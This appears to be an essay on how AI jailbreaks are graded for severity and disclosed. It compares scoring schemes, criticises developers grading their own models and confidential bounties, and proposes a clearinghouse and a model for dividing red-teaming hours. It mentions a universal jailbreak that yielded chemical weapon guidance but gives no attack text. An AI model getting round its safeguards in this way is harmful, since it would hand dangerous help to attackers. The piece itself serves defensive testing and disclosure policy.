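0DIN's formula has no equivalent of capability gain. One of its five standard tests measures whether a model reproduces text from a Harry Potter novel, which anyone can borrow from a library. Such a test can show that a safeguard failed, but not that the failure helped anyone do harm. But *V* and *M* include information that the CJS axes leave out. If a jailbreak works on models from five vendors and one vendor fixes its model, attackers can still use the other four vendors' models.

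### Who decides that a jailbreak is narrow

A scale helps only if someone applies it fairly. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the CJS scale but object that developers usually grade reports about their own models, often by unpublished rules. A developer that boasts that its models withstood outside tests has a reason to call a new jailbreak narrow or minor. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and he reports that developers dispute the severity of even its findings.

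Researchers may also be unable to tell anyone else about a jailbreak they find, because the bounties that Anthropic and OpenAI run for CBRN jailbreaks require confidentiality agreements. Participants in Anthropic's programme need Anthropic's express consent to discuss a jailbreak outside it, even after the jailbreak has been fixed. It's unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, which is a particular problem for attacks that transfer between models.

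Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced detailed guidance on a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

After the export controls, Anthropic set up a more open channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar channels for other harms and, later, an independent clearinghouse like the one software security has had since 1988. It would grade reports, notify every affected developer, and allow a limited time for fixes before publication.

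If the clearinghouse also published each jailbreak's breadth and severity, outsiders could check a developer's claim that a failure was narrow.

### Dividing a testing budget

If the main concern is novices building weapons, testers should spend most of their time on broad attacks and measure them on many new questions. If the concern is that a single answer could do severe harm, they should list the few requests where that is possible and search hard for attacks on each. If they spread the same effort evenly over thousands of benchmark requests, most of it would go to failures that hardly matter.

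The CJS scale adds an early check that takes little effort. A tester can send each successful request to weaker public models and deprioritize answers that those models also give, as long as the request is hard enough to reveal a difference. Under 0DIN's formula, testers would spend more of the budget trying successful attacks on other companies' models. For agents, the list of severe requests should include single actions, such as deleting a database, and testers should check whether an attack still works after many steps.

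How much to spend on each search depends on how many severe requests there are. Suppose a tester has 1,000 hours, and a universal jailbreak takes 500 hours to find on average. There are also *k* severe requests, and finding a narrow attack on any one of them takes 100 hours on average. Each failure, whether universal or narrow, would do the same harm *H* if nobody found and fixed it. If the chance of success is constant in every hour of searching, spending *x* hours on the universal jailbreak and dividing the rest equally prevents an expected harm of:

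*H*(1 − e<sup>−*x*/500</sup>) + *kH*(1 − e<sup>−(1000 − *x*)/(100*k*)</sup>)

| Severe single requests | Best number of hours on the universal jailbreak | Hours on narrow attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 699 | 301 |
| 2 | 484 | 516 |
| 5 | 98 | 902 |

If there is only one severe request, most of the hours go to the universal search, even though both failures would do equal harm, because a few hundred hours will probably be enough to find the narrow attack. With five severe requests, the narrow searches take nearly all the hours. The universal search is worth more than in this example if the same jailbreak would also unlock the severe requests, or if it would do more harm than any single narrow failure.
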